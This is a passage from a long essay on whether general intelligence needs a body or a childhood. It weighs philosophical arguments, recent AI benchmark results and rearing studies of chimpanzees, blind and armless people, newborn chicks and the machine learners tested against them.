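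One part of the enactivist case does concern ability. A waiter carrying drinks through a party notices the child running towards him and ignores the colour of the curtains. AI researchers have long struggled to explain how a machine could pick out what matters from an endless list of facts, which they call the frame problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that things stand out for us because of our bodies and needs. He thought a computer would need a detailed description of a body and motivations like ours, which nobody could supply. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese still describe this sensitivity to relevance as difficult to engineer in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022). They discuss a proposal to build agents whose values would come from stable, self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving, a less demanding requirement than a metabolism.

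If Dreyfus is right, a machine with nothing at stake should be bad at telling what is relevant. Language models have nothing at stake in the enactivists' sense, yet they can usually find the relevant sentence in a long document. This is evidence against his claim when the problems are written, but it doesn't show whether a robot waiter could manage the party.

### A body that teaches

In the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to robots that built a detailed internal model of a room, planned a route and only then moved, because the room might have changed by then. He instead built robots from layers of simple behaviours. One layer might steer away from obstacles, for example, while another made the robot wander. These robots kept checking their surroundings, which Brooks called using the world as its own best model. He hoped to start with insect-level intelligence and work upwards.

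A decade later, as Froese and Ziemke recount, Brooks observed that animals still behaved far more flexibly than any robot, and he wondered whether researchers had missed some organising principle of living things. Froese and Ziemke add that by 2009 no one had yet convincingly shown that the approach could handle higher-level thinking. Brooks's robots showed that having a body can greatly reduce the reasoning a machine needs to do, but not that it would eventually lead a machine to reason.

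The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people understand abstract things in terms of bodily experience. We say that prices rise, spirits sink and arguments need support. A child who pours water into a glass sees the level go up as the amount increases, and can later use the same connection to think about prices. On this view, general intelligence might need a body, because a machine that had never handled anything would lack the experience it needs to understand abstract ideas.

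Kremelberg, in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, draws the strongest conclusion, that AGI needs a physical body as similar as possible to a human one. The main evidence is that brain areas involved in movement also become active when people understand language about actions. Even in human brains, this activity might accompany understanding without producing it, and a machine could process language differently. Kremelberg partly allows for this, saying that if bodily experience isn't the only way to give a machine's symbols meaning, it may "at least be an efficient approach".

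Fellous and colleagues more cautiously hypothesize that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence. They count simulated bodies, provided that the system senses and acts on its surroundings and keeps its identity over time. They point out that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body, and that human abilities evolved gradually from those of other animals. But all those agents also have a metabolism and parents, so the examples cannot show which shared features are essential.

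They also suggest that language models may already have "simulated" general intelligence and that a body may be the key to "actual" general intelligence. Unless some test can distinguish the two, this distinction makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders could call any success without a body "simulated".

In *Post-Embodied AI*, Goertzel (2004) gives better reasons for wanting a body, though he denies that one is strictly necessary. His best example is the word "in". Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense in formal logic, gave the word 14 different senses, and Goertzel thought they still missed its essential meaning. A child has met thousands of cases, such as milk in a cup and a foot in a shoe, and can compare a new case with any of them. He also argues that moving a body gives a learner practice at pursuing goals over seconds and hours, and that keeping track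 of its own body helps it practice keeping track of its own mind.

Goertzel wanted a system to learn from conversation and databases as well as through its body. He called this "impure" embodiment, in contrast to "pure" embodiment, in which a machine knows only what it learns through its body. For example, someone can simply tell the system that a person who is given something then has it. Whether the giver still has it depends on what was given. If Ben gives Izabela a ball, he no longer has it, but if he gives her a cold, he may still have it. There are far too many exceptions like this to write down, so Goertzel would let the system learn them by watching people give things to one another. Correcting a rule it already had would be much easier than discovering the rule from nothing. He recognised that the engineering difficulty is getting what the system learns from its senses to match up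 with what it learns from words.

In 2004 Goertzel expected teaching by conversation alone to be painfully slow. He knew that text on the internet already contained a vast amount of common sense, but he thought a program would need common sense to understand the language well enough to extract it. Language models have largely avoided this problem by acquiring both together as they learn to predict text. That removes one of his main practical reasons for thinking words would not be enough, though learning from text doesn't replace the practice a body gives.

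### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers asks whether a being could think without ever having had senses. He calls such a being a pure thinker. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined something close to it, a man created fully grown and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching each other. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed.

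Chalmers asks the reader to imagine a computer with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Nothing in this description seems contradictory, so he argues that we should accept that such a thinker is possible unless we find a reason not to, such as a discovery that all thinking involves sensing.

Several theories might give a reason to think that general intelligence needs a body. Some psychologists and philosophers hold that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience, and others that all thought involves the body or its movements. Chalmers replies that the evidence supports only weaker versions of these theories, which apply to some concepts rather than all. For example, the concept "red" plausibly depends on having seen red, but there is much less reason to think that "two" depends on having seen anything.

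A pure thinker could think about numbers, logic, causes and its own existence, and it could speculate about what causes its thoughts. But it couldn't fully grasp redness, pain or dancing, and perhaps not space. Language would greatly expand what it could think about. If it could read about Barack Obama, it could think about him, because his name would connect the thinker to him through the people who use the name. Most people who think about Obama came to do so in much the same way.

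Critics can object that being able to imagine something doesn't make it possible, and Chalmers describes his own quick arguments as far from conclusive. A more serious gap for a machine that has to learn is that he imagines the pure thinker already complete and doesn't explain how it came to think. He also considers it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never develop the ability to think. Pure thinkers might therefore be possible even if a mind can't learn to think without senses.

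Chalmers also asks whether senses improve thinking that doesn't strictly require them. OpenAI gave standardised exams to two versions of GPT-4, one trained on text alone and one trained on images as well, and their scores were usually equal or very close. Chalmers argues that a powerful enough model should answer written questions as well from a description as from a picture, if both contain the same information. But much of that information came from people who could see, so a model that succeeds without vision may still depend on human vision.

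### Sutton's two arguments

Richard Sutton helped to develop reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation win "by a large margin". Researchers tend to build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. But as computing power gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it overtake these programs. One of his examples is chess, where the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. He also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so designers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.

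CogPrime, with its six kinds of memory and ready-made language software, looks like the sort of design Sutton warns against. But his lesson describes a pattern in the history of AI that may not always hold. General methods won when they had plenty of data and huge numbers of attempts, and a robot learning in one preschool would have much less of both. If Zador is right that children start with the results of evolution, a general learner would have to make up for lacking them.

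Sutton doesn't see his essay as an argument for ever larger language models, though many people do. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he predicted that people would one day see language models as a "momentary fixation". In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that systems trained on human data are approaching the limits of what they can learn from it. They expect the next generation of agents to learn mainly from their own experience.

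This brings Sutton close to Goertzel, although they disagree about how much to build in first. But "experience" here does not have to involve a body. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated around 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It learned from the results of its own actions, and its only environment was that program. A system can therefore learn by acting without having a body, so evidence that this kind of learning is valuable does not show that a body is.

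### Test results without a childhood

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this kind of learning. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%.

On the same day in September 2026, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, obtained with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games and manages what it has to work with. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison with other models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the information available to it at any moment. The 37-point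 difference suggests that handling a record of recent experience well can matter a great deal, as designers of cognitive architectures have long believed.

Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, contains research-level problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

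High test scores do not show that a system can do the full range of human mental work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original studies rejected both results. The paper covers only two cases, and its main trials used an older model than Astra, but it shows how a system can excel at well-defined problems and still fall short on open-ended ones.

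Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, objects more generally that rising benchmark scores cannot show that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence, because no benchmark tests them all. He lists 23 candidate requirements, including that symbols be grounded in something other than symbols. He is right that the tests are incomplete, but he keeps a requirement only if a system without it would fail at some substantial class of tasks. That class shrinks whenever a system without a body succeeds at a task thought to require one, so people who think a body is necessary should say which tasks they expect such systems to keep failing.

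In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) points out that models trained on images as well as text have an element of sensory grounding, and that models trained to control robots have an element of bodily grounding. But a model trained on photographs of a cup never picks one up, drops it and sees what happens, as a child does.

### What words leave out

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues measured one thing that language models miss by comparing how people and models rate about 4,400 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people had rated words for qualities such as how pleasant or concrete their meanings are. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how strongly they experience what each word refers to through each sense and through actions with different parts of the body. A rose, for example, should score high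 for smell and low for actions with the feet.

The researchers asked several language models for the same kinds of ratings and compared them with the human ones. The models agreed with people best on qualities that have little to do with the senses or movement, less well on the senses, and least well on actions. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual ratings.

This roughly fits Chalmers's argument that a thinker without senses would have only a partial grasp of sensory and bodily concepts. It also supports the people who see a body as a teacher, because training on images helped most where they would expect it to. The models with vision differed from the others in other ways too, so vision may not explain the whole improvement. But the study measured how closely the models' ratings resemble ours, not how well the models reason. A system could misjudge how much people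 use their feet when they think about a garden and still give excellent advice on planting one. The models are also several generations older than Astra.

Robots make the gap much more obvious. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest for household robots in a realistic simulation, a two-armed robot had to complete 50 long tasks, such as picking up toys. The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations, totalling more than 1,200 hours, recorded by people controlling the robot remotely. The winners, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, reported an overall score of 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Robots have probably improved since then, but language models were already doing far better in mathematics.

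The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this contrast in the 1980s. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Part of the explanation today is that people have already written an enormous amount of text, while someone has to produce a robot's training data one movement at a time. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day gets 1,200 hours of experience in a little over three months. This comparison overstates the child's learning, because a baby doesn't spend that time on demonstrations of housework, but it also leaves out the other data that the winners' starting model had trained on.

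Many engineers now start with a model trained on text and images and then teach it to control a robot. Chalmers reports that what a model learned from text can often be adapted for physical action with only brief further training. This approach is close to the mixture of reading and experience that Goertzel recommended in 2004, but it uses far more reading than experience. It also reverses the order in which children learn, since they handle objects for years before reading about them.

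### Necessary and sufficient

The test results are strong evidence that a machine can have much of human intelligence without copying the brain. Language models copy little of the brain, yet they now do very well at reasoning that few people can manage. Anyone who thinks copying is necessary has to name abilities that such systems will never have, and lasting memory, open-ended research and physical skill are better candidates than mathematics. The results also count against the idea that a machine needs its own body to learn to reason, but not against the idea that human bodies shaped the text it learned from.

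Language models provide very little evidence about whether a human-like childhood would be enough for human-level general intelligence, because none of them had one. Their developers trained them on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and what a machine learns from text is a poor guide to what another would learn from blocks, balls and a teacher.

Progress in language models may make Goertzel's claim harder to test. The obvious way to build a capable robot child today is to put a language model inside it. If the robot reached human-level intelligence, its upbringing might have contributed little. To test the claim, researchers would have to raise a robot that had never learned from a language model's training text, or at least compare two copies of the same system, one with the upbringing and one without.

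## Experience against inborn structure: the evidence from rearing

Nobody has raised a robot child in that way. But researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes and machines in virtual copies of a chick's cage, and they have studied people who grew up without sight or without arms. These cases give some idea of how much a learner gets from its upbringing and how much is inborn.

Alan Turing, whose idea of a child machine Goertzel follows, hoped to find "so little mechanism in the child brain" that programming something similar would be easy (quoted in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, 2024).

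Kellogg and Kellogg (1933), in *The Ape and the Child*, explain that ordinary life rarely shows whether heredity or environment is responsible for how a person develops. They discuss children found living wild, such as a boy of 11 or 12 whom hunters caught in a French forest in 1799. A doctor spent a long time teaching him, with little success. The boy may have been disabled from birth, or the lessons may have come too late to replace the habits he had formed in the forest. Nobody knew what he had been like as a baby, so neither explanation could be ruled out. The Kelloggs wanted a comparison that held either heredity or environment constant, so that any difference had to come from the other.

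The main cases come close to this, though none of them holds anything perfectly constant:

| Learner | What stayed the same | What differed | How far the learner got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees in human homes | A human upbringing | Brain and body | Many human habits, a few spoken words, no clear grammar |
| People born blind or without arms | A human brain and human company | Senses or limbs | Most of the knowledge and perception that others have |
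| Machines in virtual chick cages | The surroundings | Brain and body | Far behind the chicks or level with them, depending on the test |
| Models trained on a child's recordings | Some of what a child saw and heard | The learner, which could not act | Some word meanings |

### Chimpanzees in human homes

In 1931 the Kelloggs borrowed a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her beside their son Donald, because they thought it would be "morally outrageous" to do the reverse and leave a healthy baby in the jungle. According to Edublox's *Kellogg’s Study*, Gua was seven and a half months old and Donald was ten months. She wore nappies and later rompers, sat in a high chair and got a kiss goodnight. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the couple tested both infants for 12 hours a day, seven days a week, for nine months.

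Gua beat Donald in physical tests, such as getting a cookie hung from a string. At first she also responded correctly to more spoken phrases, but by the end Donald had a small lead, about 107 phrases to 95. She never spoke. Gizmodo reports that Donald, who was slow to talk, began to copy her hunger barks.

Time's *Babe & Ape*, a review of the Kelloggs' book, concluded that Gua behaved like a child except where her body and brain prevented it. That conclusion is hard to dispute because it would fit almost any result. The experiment was also short, and it started late by the Kelloggs' own reasoning, since they considered the first years of life, and even infancy, especially important.

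The chimpanzee Viki is a better test. The psychologist Keith Hayes and his wife Catherine adopted her in 1947, when she was a few days old, and she lived with them for about six years. Mississippi State University's *Viki Says “Mama”* describes her as a baby who hardly babbled. The Hayeses began voice lessons when she was five months old, and she took another five months to make even crude sounds on command. She said "mama" at 21 months, according to the university's *Complete Index of Viki Tapes*, and by two and a half she could also say "papa" and "cup". The only other word she learned to say was "up". She understood a few dozen spoken words but never learned to combine them. The Hayeses thought that, apart from language, she developed much as a child does.

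Viki also barked at food as other chimpanzees do, without lessons and presumably without ever having heard the sound. She needed 16 months of lessons to learn to say "mama".

### How much of the failure was in the mouth

A chimpanzee's mouth is badly suited to speech, so Viki might have had more to say than she could pronounce. Ekström (2023), in *Viki’s First Words*, analysed the only widely available recording of her speech, in which she says "papa" three times and "cup" once. Her "papa" sounded the same each time, so she had evidently learned it. But she said the words without vowels and without using her voice. Ekström suggests that her tongue, which was longer and flatter than a human's, limited the sounds she could make.

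In 2016, however, Tecumseh Fitch and colleagues used X-ray films of a macaque to calculate that even a monkey's vocal tract could produce enough different vowels for intelligible speech. They argued that monkeys lack a brain that can control it. This was a calculation about macaques and not a demonstration in chimpanzees, but it makes it harder to blame chimpanzees' failure to speak on anatomy alone.

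Later researchers avoided the problem by teaching apes to sign. In the 1970s, people who used American Sign Language raised a chimpanzee called Nim from the age of two weeks. He learned about 125 signs and produced thousands of combinations. But his combinations didn't get steadily longer the way a child's do, and many repeated what a teacher had just signed. His longest had 16 signs and was mostly a repeated request for an orange. The researchers who raised him found no evidence that he used grammar.

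Apes do better at understanding. Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to communicate with a keyboard of symbols, which he first picked up while researchers were trying to teach his adoptive mother. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported giving him 660 spoken requests, many of them odd enough that he couldn't rely on habit. At the age of eight, he carried out about 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl, who would soon have far surpassed him.

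The limits of a chimpanzee's mouth therefore explain much of the difference between Viki's four words and Nim's 125 signs, but not why Nim's signing never became a language. Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues found that deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign invent their own gestures and combine them in a consistent order, with more structure than their parents' gestures have. Nim's signing did not reach that level of structure despite years of lessons.

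Zimmer (2024) notes in The New York Times that taking the infants from their mothers for these experiments was probably traumatic, and that by the 1980s many scientists had dismissed the results. A frightened or lonely chimpanzee may learn less than it could, so Viki's four words do not establish the limit for her species. But Kanzi, who grew up with an adoptive mother of his own species, did not develop human-level language either.

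### People without sight or without arms

A chimpanzee raised like a human can still lack human language, so perhaps a human brain can manage with an unusual upbringing. Empiricist philosophers such as John Locke thought that people born blind, who have never seen a colour or the outline of a giraffe, could learn only empty words about such things.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35, to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour.

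The blind participants seemed to work out what animals look like from what kind of animal each one is and where it lives. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a mammal that flies can infer that it has fur and is shaped rather like a bird. The participants' mistakes fitted this explanation. If they had been remembering what sighted people told them, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people found the easiest feature to put into words, but they did not.

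In a 2021 follow-up study, Bedny's group found that blind people knew fewer facts about the colours of things, such as bananas, but reasoned about colour much as sighted people do. Blind and sighted people both expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour more often than two cars, because nature fixes the colour of bananas and a stop sign's purpose fixes its colour. So blind people have some understanding of colour beyond the words, but the study doesn't show that they know what yellow looks like, which is the part of the concept Chalmers thinks depends on sight.

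*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza, 2016) reports a similar test involving limbs. Some psychologists hold that people understand a movement by imitating it in the parts of the brain that control their own bodies. If so, someone who has never had arms should have trouble following what other people do with theirs. The researchers ran eight experiments with five people born with missing or severely shortened upper limbs. The five varied somewhat, but they recognised, predicted and remembered arm movements as well as other people did.

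When people watch an arm move, they tend to see it slightly ahead of where it is, unless that would put it in an awkward position for a human body. Psychologists had taken this error as a sign that viewers silently imitate the movement, yet the people without arms made the same error. This result also weakens Kremelberg's argument from activity in the brain's movement areas, although the result concerns watching other people rather than understanding language.

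Five people is a very small sample, though eight experiments on each make a fluke less likely. A more important limitation is that all these people had human brains, other senses and a lifetime of conversation. The blind participants lived among sighted people, whose language is full of information about appearance. So the studies support the fairly narrow conclusion that a human brain can do without a particular sense or limb if it can get related information another way.

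### A chick's first two weeks

Researchers cannot control everything a human baby sees, and doing so for most laboratory animals is nearly as hard. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that newborn rats and monkeys need a parent, which becomes part of what they see. Chicks can survive alone from the first day. They also imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see early in life and try to stay near it, so their movements reveal which object they recognise.

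In a study published in 2013, Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and put each one in a chamber with a screen at either end. For a week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual shape that rocked through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object, usually from an angle the chick had never seen, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. Pixel by pixel, the unfamiliar object was usually more similar to what the chick had seen in the first week.

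In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) report that after a week with one object, seen from one side, chicks could recognise it from other sides. A learner that simply matched pictures would have gone to the wrong screen. The chicks scored 79% when they saw the object from a familiar angle and 69% when the angle was new, compared with 50% for guessing.

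Chicks also have some inborn structure. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised some chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. This rule was as predictable as the natural one. After four days and thousands of examples, when the researchers hid the object, the chicks searched for it behind the screen where it had disappeared, just as chicks raised in a normal world did.

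The experiment included only four chicks in each world, but all eight behaved this way. Experience can have some effect, since chicks that see objects jump from place to place in full view develop a weaker sense that hidden objects persist. But chicks evidently hatch with a strong inductive bias, and in this case thousands of contrary examples did not change it.

### Machines in the same cage

In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador and other researchers proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which a machine must match an animal's skill at interacting with the world. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. Wood's group turned this into a test of learning by giving machines the same early experience as the chicks.

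In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) built virtual copies of the chambers and put 312 simple artificial agents in them. Each agent had a virtual body with a camera, a small neural network for vision and a learning system that chose its movements. The agents' only reward came from a built-in drive to see new things. After a million steps, the researchers stopped the learning and gave the agents the chicks' test.

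All the chicks had imprinted, but only 37% of the agents had. When the object was shown from new angles, 87% of the chicks recognised it, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, apparently because it looked more like what they were used to. The agents also differed greatly from one another, even though they shared a design and a room, while the chicks were much alike. Pak and colleagues suggest that animals inherit developmental programs that keep their learning on a useful course.

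But in the same year, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, reported that machines could match the chicks. They used vision transformers, which process images with the type of network behind most language models and start with no built-in knowledge of objects or space. The researchers recorded 80,000 images through the camera of an agent moving around the virtual chamber. They trained each network to give similar descriptions to images that came within about a third of a second of each other, because images that close in time usually show the same object.

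Pak and colleagues required an agent to gather its own views, become attached to the object, recognise it and walk to it. Pandey and colleagues instead supplied the views and tested whether the finished network contained enough information to tell the two objects apart. They did this by training a simple classifier on the network's output, using correctly labelled images. In the main comparison, the classifier was given labelled examples from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, whereas the chicks received no labels. The classifier also performed about as well as the chicks when it was given labels from only one range.

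A better type of network doesn't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues had already obtained similar results with convolutional networks, the same general type the failed agents used for vision. In the 2023 comparison, convolutional networks did slightly better than the transformers. Pak and colleagues suspected the trouble was in memory, decisions and action. Their agents' built-in reward for novelty probably didn't help either, since it is an odd way to produce attachment to something familiar.

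*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) fixed that problem by rewarding agents according to how much of their view the object filled. The basic agents all learned to approach it. When the researchers put the object against a new background, the chicks recognised it reliably, but none of the agents did, whichever of the tested networks they used. Each agent had seen only one object on one background, and its reward gave it no reason to separate the two. The chicks separated them without such a reward.

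The successful networks trained on 80,000 images, far fewer than the 430,000 or so that Pandey and colleagues estimate a newborn animal takes in on its first day. However, the networks went through their images 100 times, which makes eight million viewings, while a chick gets about three million in a week by the same estimate. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are close enough to cast doubt on the idea that these networks need vastly more data than an animal.

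### What the machines had built in

Later work shows that even these "generic" learners had more help than the name suggests. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) found that untrained transformers group objects by colour. After training on views from a virtual chick chamber containing a single object, all but the smallest transformers grouped new objects by shape.

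The researchers then removed parts of the experience. When they shuffled the order of the images, the transformers didn't learn shape. The transformers mostly failed, or learned it only partly, when the virtual chick couldn't move its head or jumped from place to place instead of walking. For one size of network, nine out of ten learned shape with free movement, but only four out of ten did when the chick couldn't move closer to or further from the object.

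Convolutional networks learned shape in nearly all these conditions. Their design assumes that neighbouring parts of an image belong together, which is roughly true of the world. Their success is the clearest demonstration in these studies that built-in structure and experience can partly replace each other. But more built-in structure does not make a network more like a chick. According to Pandey and colleagues, transformers share the chicks' pattern of successes and failures in recognising objects, and convolutional networks do not.

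The transformers had also trained on copies of their images with randomly altered colours. Without these copies, they kept grouping objects by colour. But the researchers could replace the copies with a crude model of the human eye, which sees colour well only in a small area at the centre. Networks with this artificial eye learned shape from videos that people had recorded with head-mounted cameras, but failed to when the researchers made the coloured area much larger. So part of what a newborn inherits may be in the eye rather than the brain.

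Another part may come from waves of activity that sweep across the retina before birth, when the animal has not yet seen anything. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained small transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of these waves. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shapes, and each layer responded to a larger area of the image than the one before. Newborn visual systems are organised the same way.

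The researchers may be right to conclude that genes don't have to specify this organisation, but genes still have to build a retina that produces the waves and a brain that learns from them. The animal therefore inherits a process that generates suitable experience, and an engineer would have to supply something equivalent. In a 2026 conference talk, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, Samantha Wood also gave built-in structure a large role, describing perception and cognition as emerging when general-purpose networks are combined with "structured, domain-optimized bodies".

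Nearly all these experiments come from one research group, so replication by others would be valuable. They also concern only the first days of a bird's life. It is impressive that a network can recognise a rotating object, but nobody has shown that the same approach leads to reasoning or conversation.

### One child's recordings

Researchers can't raise a human baby in a controlled chamber, but they can record its experience with a head-mounted camera. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video recorded by one boy between the ages of six and 25 months. The video included about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and covered roughly 1% of his waking life in that period.

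The network learned to match what it saw with the words it received at about the same moment. The researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the recordings. It chose the right picture 62% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. A much larger system, trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet, scored 67%. With new pictures of isolated objects, the network trained on the child's recordings scored only about 35%.

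A fairly simple network can learn to connect some words to objects from a small part of one child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of what words mean. The network had no body, but the boy's choices about what to pick up and look at shaped the video it learned from. When he picked up a ball and looked at it, the ball filled the camera's view, often while an adult was talking about it.

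In 2024, Bria Long and colleagues presented the BabyView project, which released 493 hours of better-quality video from children aged six months to five years. Models trained on more of this video performed better, but they still did worse than models trained on curated datasets, especially at vision. Children may be born with something that lets them learn more from the same images, or video may leave out too much of what they do and feel, and the comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

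The BabyLM challenge, which covers only language, has entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one category and 100 million in another. The larger figure is roughly what a child has heard by the early teens, and the largest language models train on many thousands of times as much. The tests include choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". The organisers reported that the winning design in the first challenge, in 2023, did better on their tests than some models trained on trillions of words.

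In 2024 the best of 31 entries was a model trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. The organisers also offered a category that combined text with images, but no entry in it beat their baseline models. Captioned pictures are a poor substitute for living among objects, so this result is weak evidence about the role of a body, but it does suggest that adding another kind of input doesn't automatically help. Scores also rose strongly with the amount of computing used, partly because a model can be trained on the same text many times. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text, which makes the comparison with a child fairer.

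These models can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, without copying the brain's language areas. The chimpanzees Viki and Nim, whose brains were far more like ours, learned no detectable grammar. This is good evidence that whatever structure a learner needs for grammar does not have to be copied from the brain. But the models were tested on choosing between two written sentences, which is much easier than what a four-year-old does with language, and they learned from words that people had already separated and spelled out.

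### What CogPrime's defenders can claim

Defenders of CogPrime have good reason to reject Turing's hope, because the chimpanzee studies show that raising a learner as a human child isn't sufficient if it lacks the right starting structure. Goertzel never proposed a blank learner, and the chick experiments suggest that programmers can write useful inborn structure without reproducing neurons, at least for early vision. The studies of blind people and people without arms also support his view that a body need not match ours in every respect, though these people had human brains to compensate for the missing sight or arms.

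Zador could use the same chimpanzees to argue for copying the brain's wiring. Viki's failure shows that she lacked something humans inherit, but it doesn't show whether that was a particular circuit, a learning rule, a drive or a larger brain. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If size explains most of the difference, engineers may be able to make up for it with more computing power, but if Viki lacked a special mechanism, someone has to discover what it is.

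Viki is also an awkward case for Goertzel. As far as anyone can tell, a chimpanzee has most of the kinds of memory on his list. It remembers facts and skills, pays attention, pursues goals and probably recalls some past events. Its faculties also work together. Viki had all this, a body with hands and about six years in a human family, yet she did not develop human-level intelligence. A defender can reply that CogPrime would have better logic and language than any ape. That may be true, but then the outcome depends on the better logic and language, and can't be predicted from the kinds of memory and the childhood alone. CogPrime also lacks the developmental mechanisms of a young brain, some of which Viki had.

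The rearing experiments do offer Goertzel's team an easy early test, which their design has always lacked. Garimella and colleagues have made their virtual chick chamber public, so anyone can put a different artificial mind inside it. Goertzel would object that a partly built CogPrime reveals little about a complete one, and a good score would not show that it could develop into a scientist. But a system meant to learn from a preschool should be able to learn one object from a week in a white room. If it needed much more experience than a chick, its developers would find out long before they had built the whole mind.

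## Would a different machine with the same experience think as we do?

A machine that learned to recognise an object as quickly as a chick does might still learn something different. Goertzel wants CogPrime to have a human-like body and world partly because they should give it biases that suit human life. How well that would work depends on how much of a concept comes from the world rather than the learner.

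### Why experience leaves a choice

Suppose a teacher shows a learner a hundred red squares and says "yes" to each, then a hundred blue circles and says "no" to each. The teacher then holds up a red circle. A learner that has concluded that red things are "yes" will say yes, while one that has concluded that squares are "yes" will say no. Both rules fit every example so far, so neither learner can tell from the lesson which rule the teacher had in mind.

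With two colours and two shapes, there are four kinds of object. A rule has to give an answer for each kind, so there are 16 possible rules (2⁴). The lesson fixes two of the answers, which leaves four rules:

| Rule: say yes to | Red square | Blue circle | Red circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | yes | no | yes | no |
| Squares | yes | no | no | yes |
| Red squares only | yes | no | no | no |
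| Everything except blue circles | yes | no | yes | yes |

Two of the four rules say yes to a red circle and two say no. Probability theory doesn't break the tie between colour and shape:

P(colour | lesson) / P(shape | lesson) = [P(colour) / P(shape)] × [P(lesson | colour) / P(lesson | shape)]

The last fraction compares how well the two rules predict the teacher's answers, and it equals 1 because both predict them perfectly. A learner that considered the colour rule four times as likely before the lesson will still do so afterwards, even if the teacher adds a million more red squares. The learner's inductive bias therefore determines what it says about the red circle.

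Richer experience doesn't remove the problem. Objects with ten yes-or-no features come in 1,024 kinds. If a teacher labels 1,000 of those kinds yes or no, about 17 million rules (2²⁴) still fit the labels. For each of the other 24 kinds, half of those rules give yes and half give no.

Most learners prefer simple rules, which eliminates nearly all of the 17 million. But whether colour or shape is simpler depends on how the learner describes objects. The transformers in the chick experiments started out favouring colour. In CogPrime, MOSES prefers short programs, and a program's length depends on which instructions its programming language provides.

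People have biases of their own. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones reported that two- and three-year-olds who learned a new name for an object tended to apply it to other objects of the same shape, even if they differed in size or texture. A parent who teaches a word by pointing relies on this bias, probably without knowing it. A robot biased towards colour would learn the wrong meaning from the same lesson.

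A learner with a body has one advantage, because it can fetch a red circle and ask about it. The answer eliminates two of the four rules, and asking about a blue square leaves only one. But the learner has to think of these questions first, and childhood is too short to test every combination.

### The case for convergence

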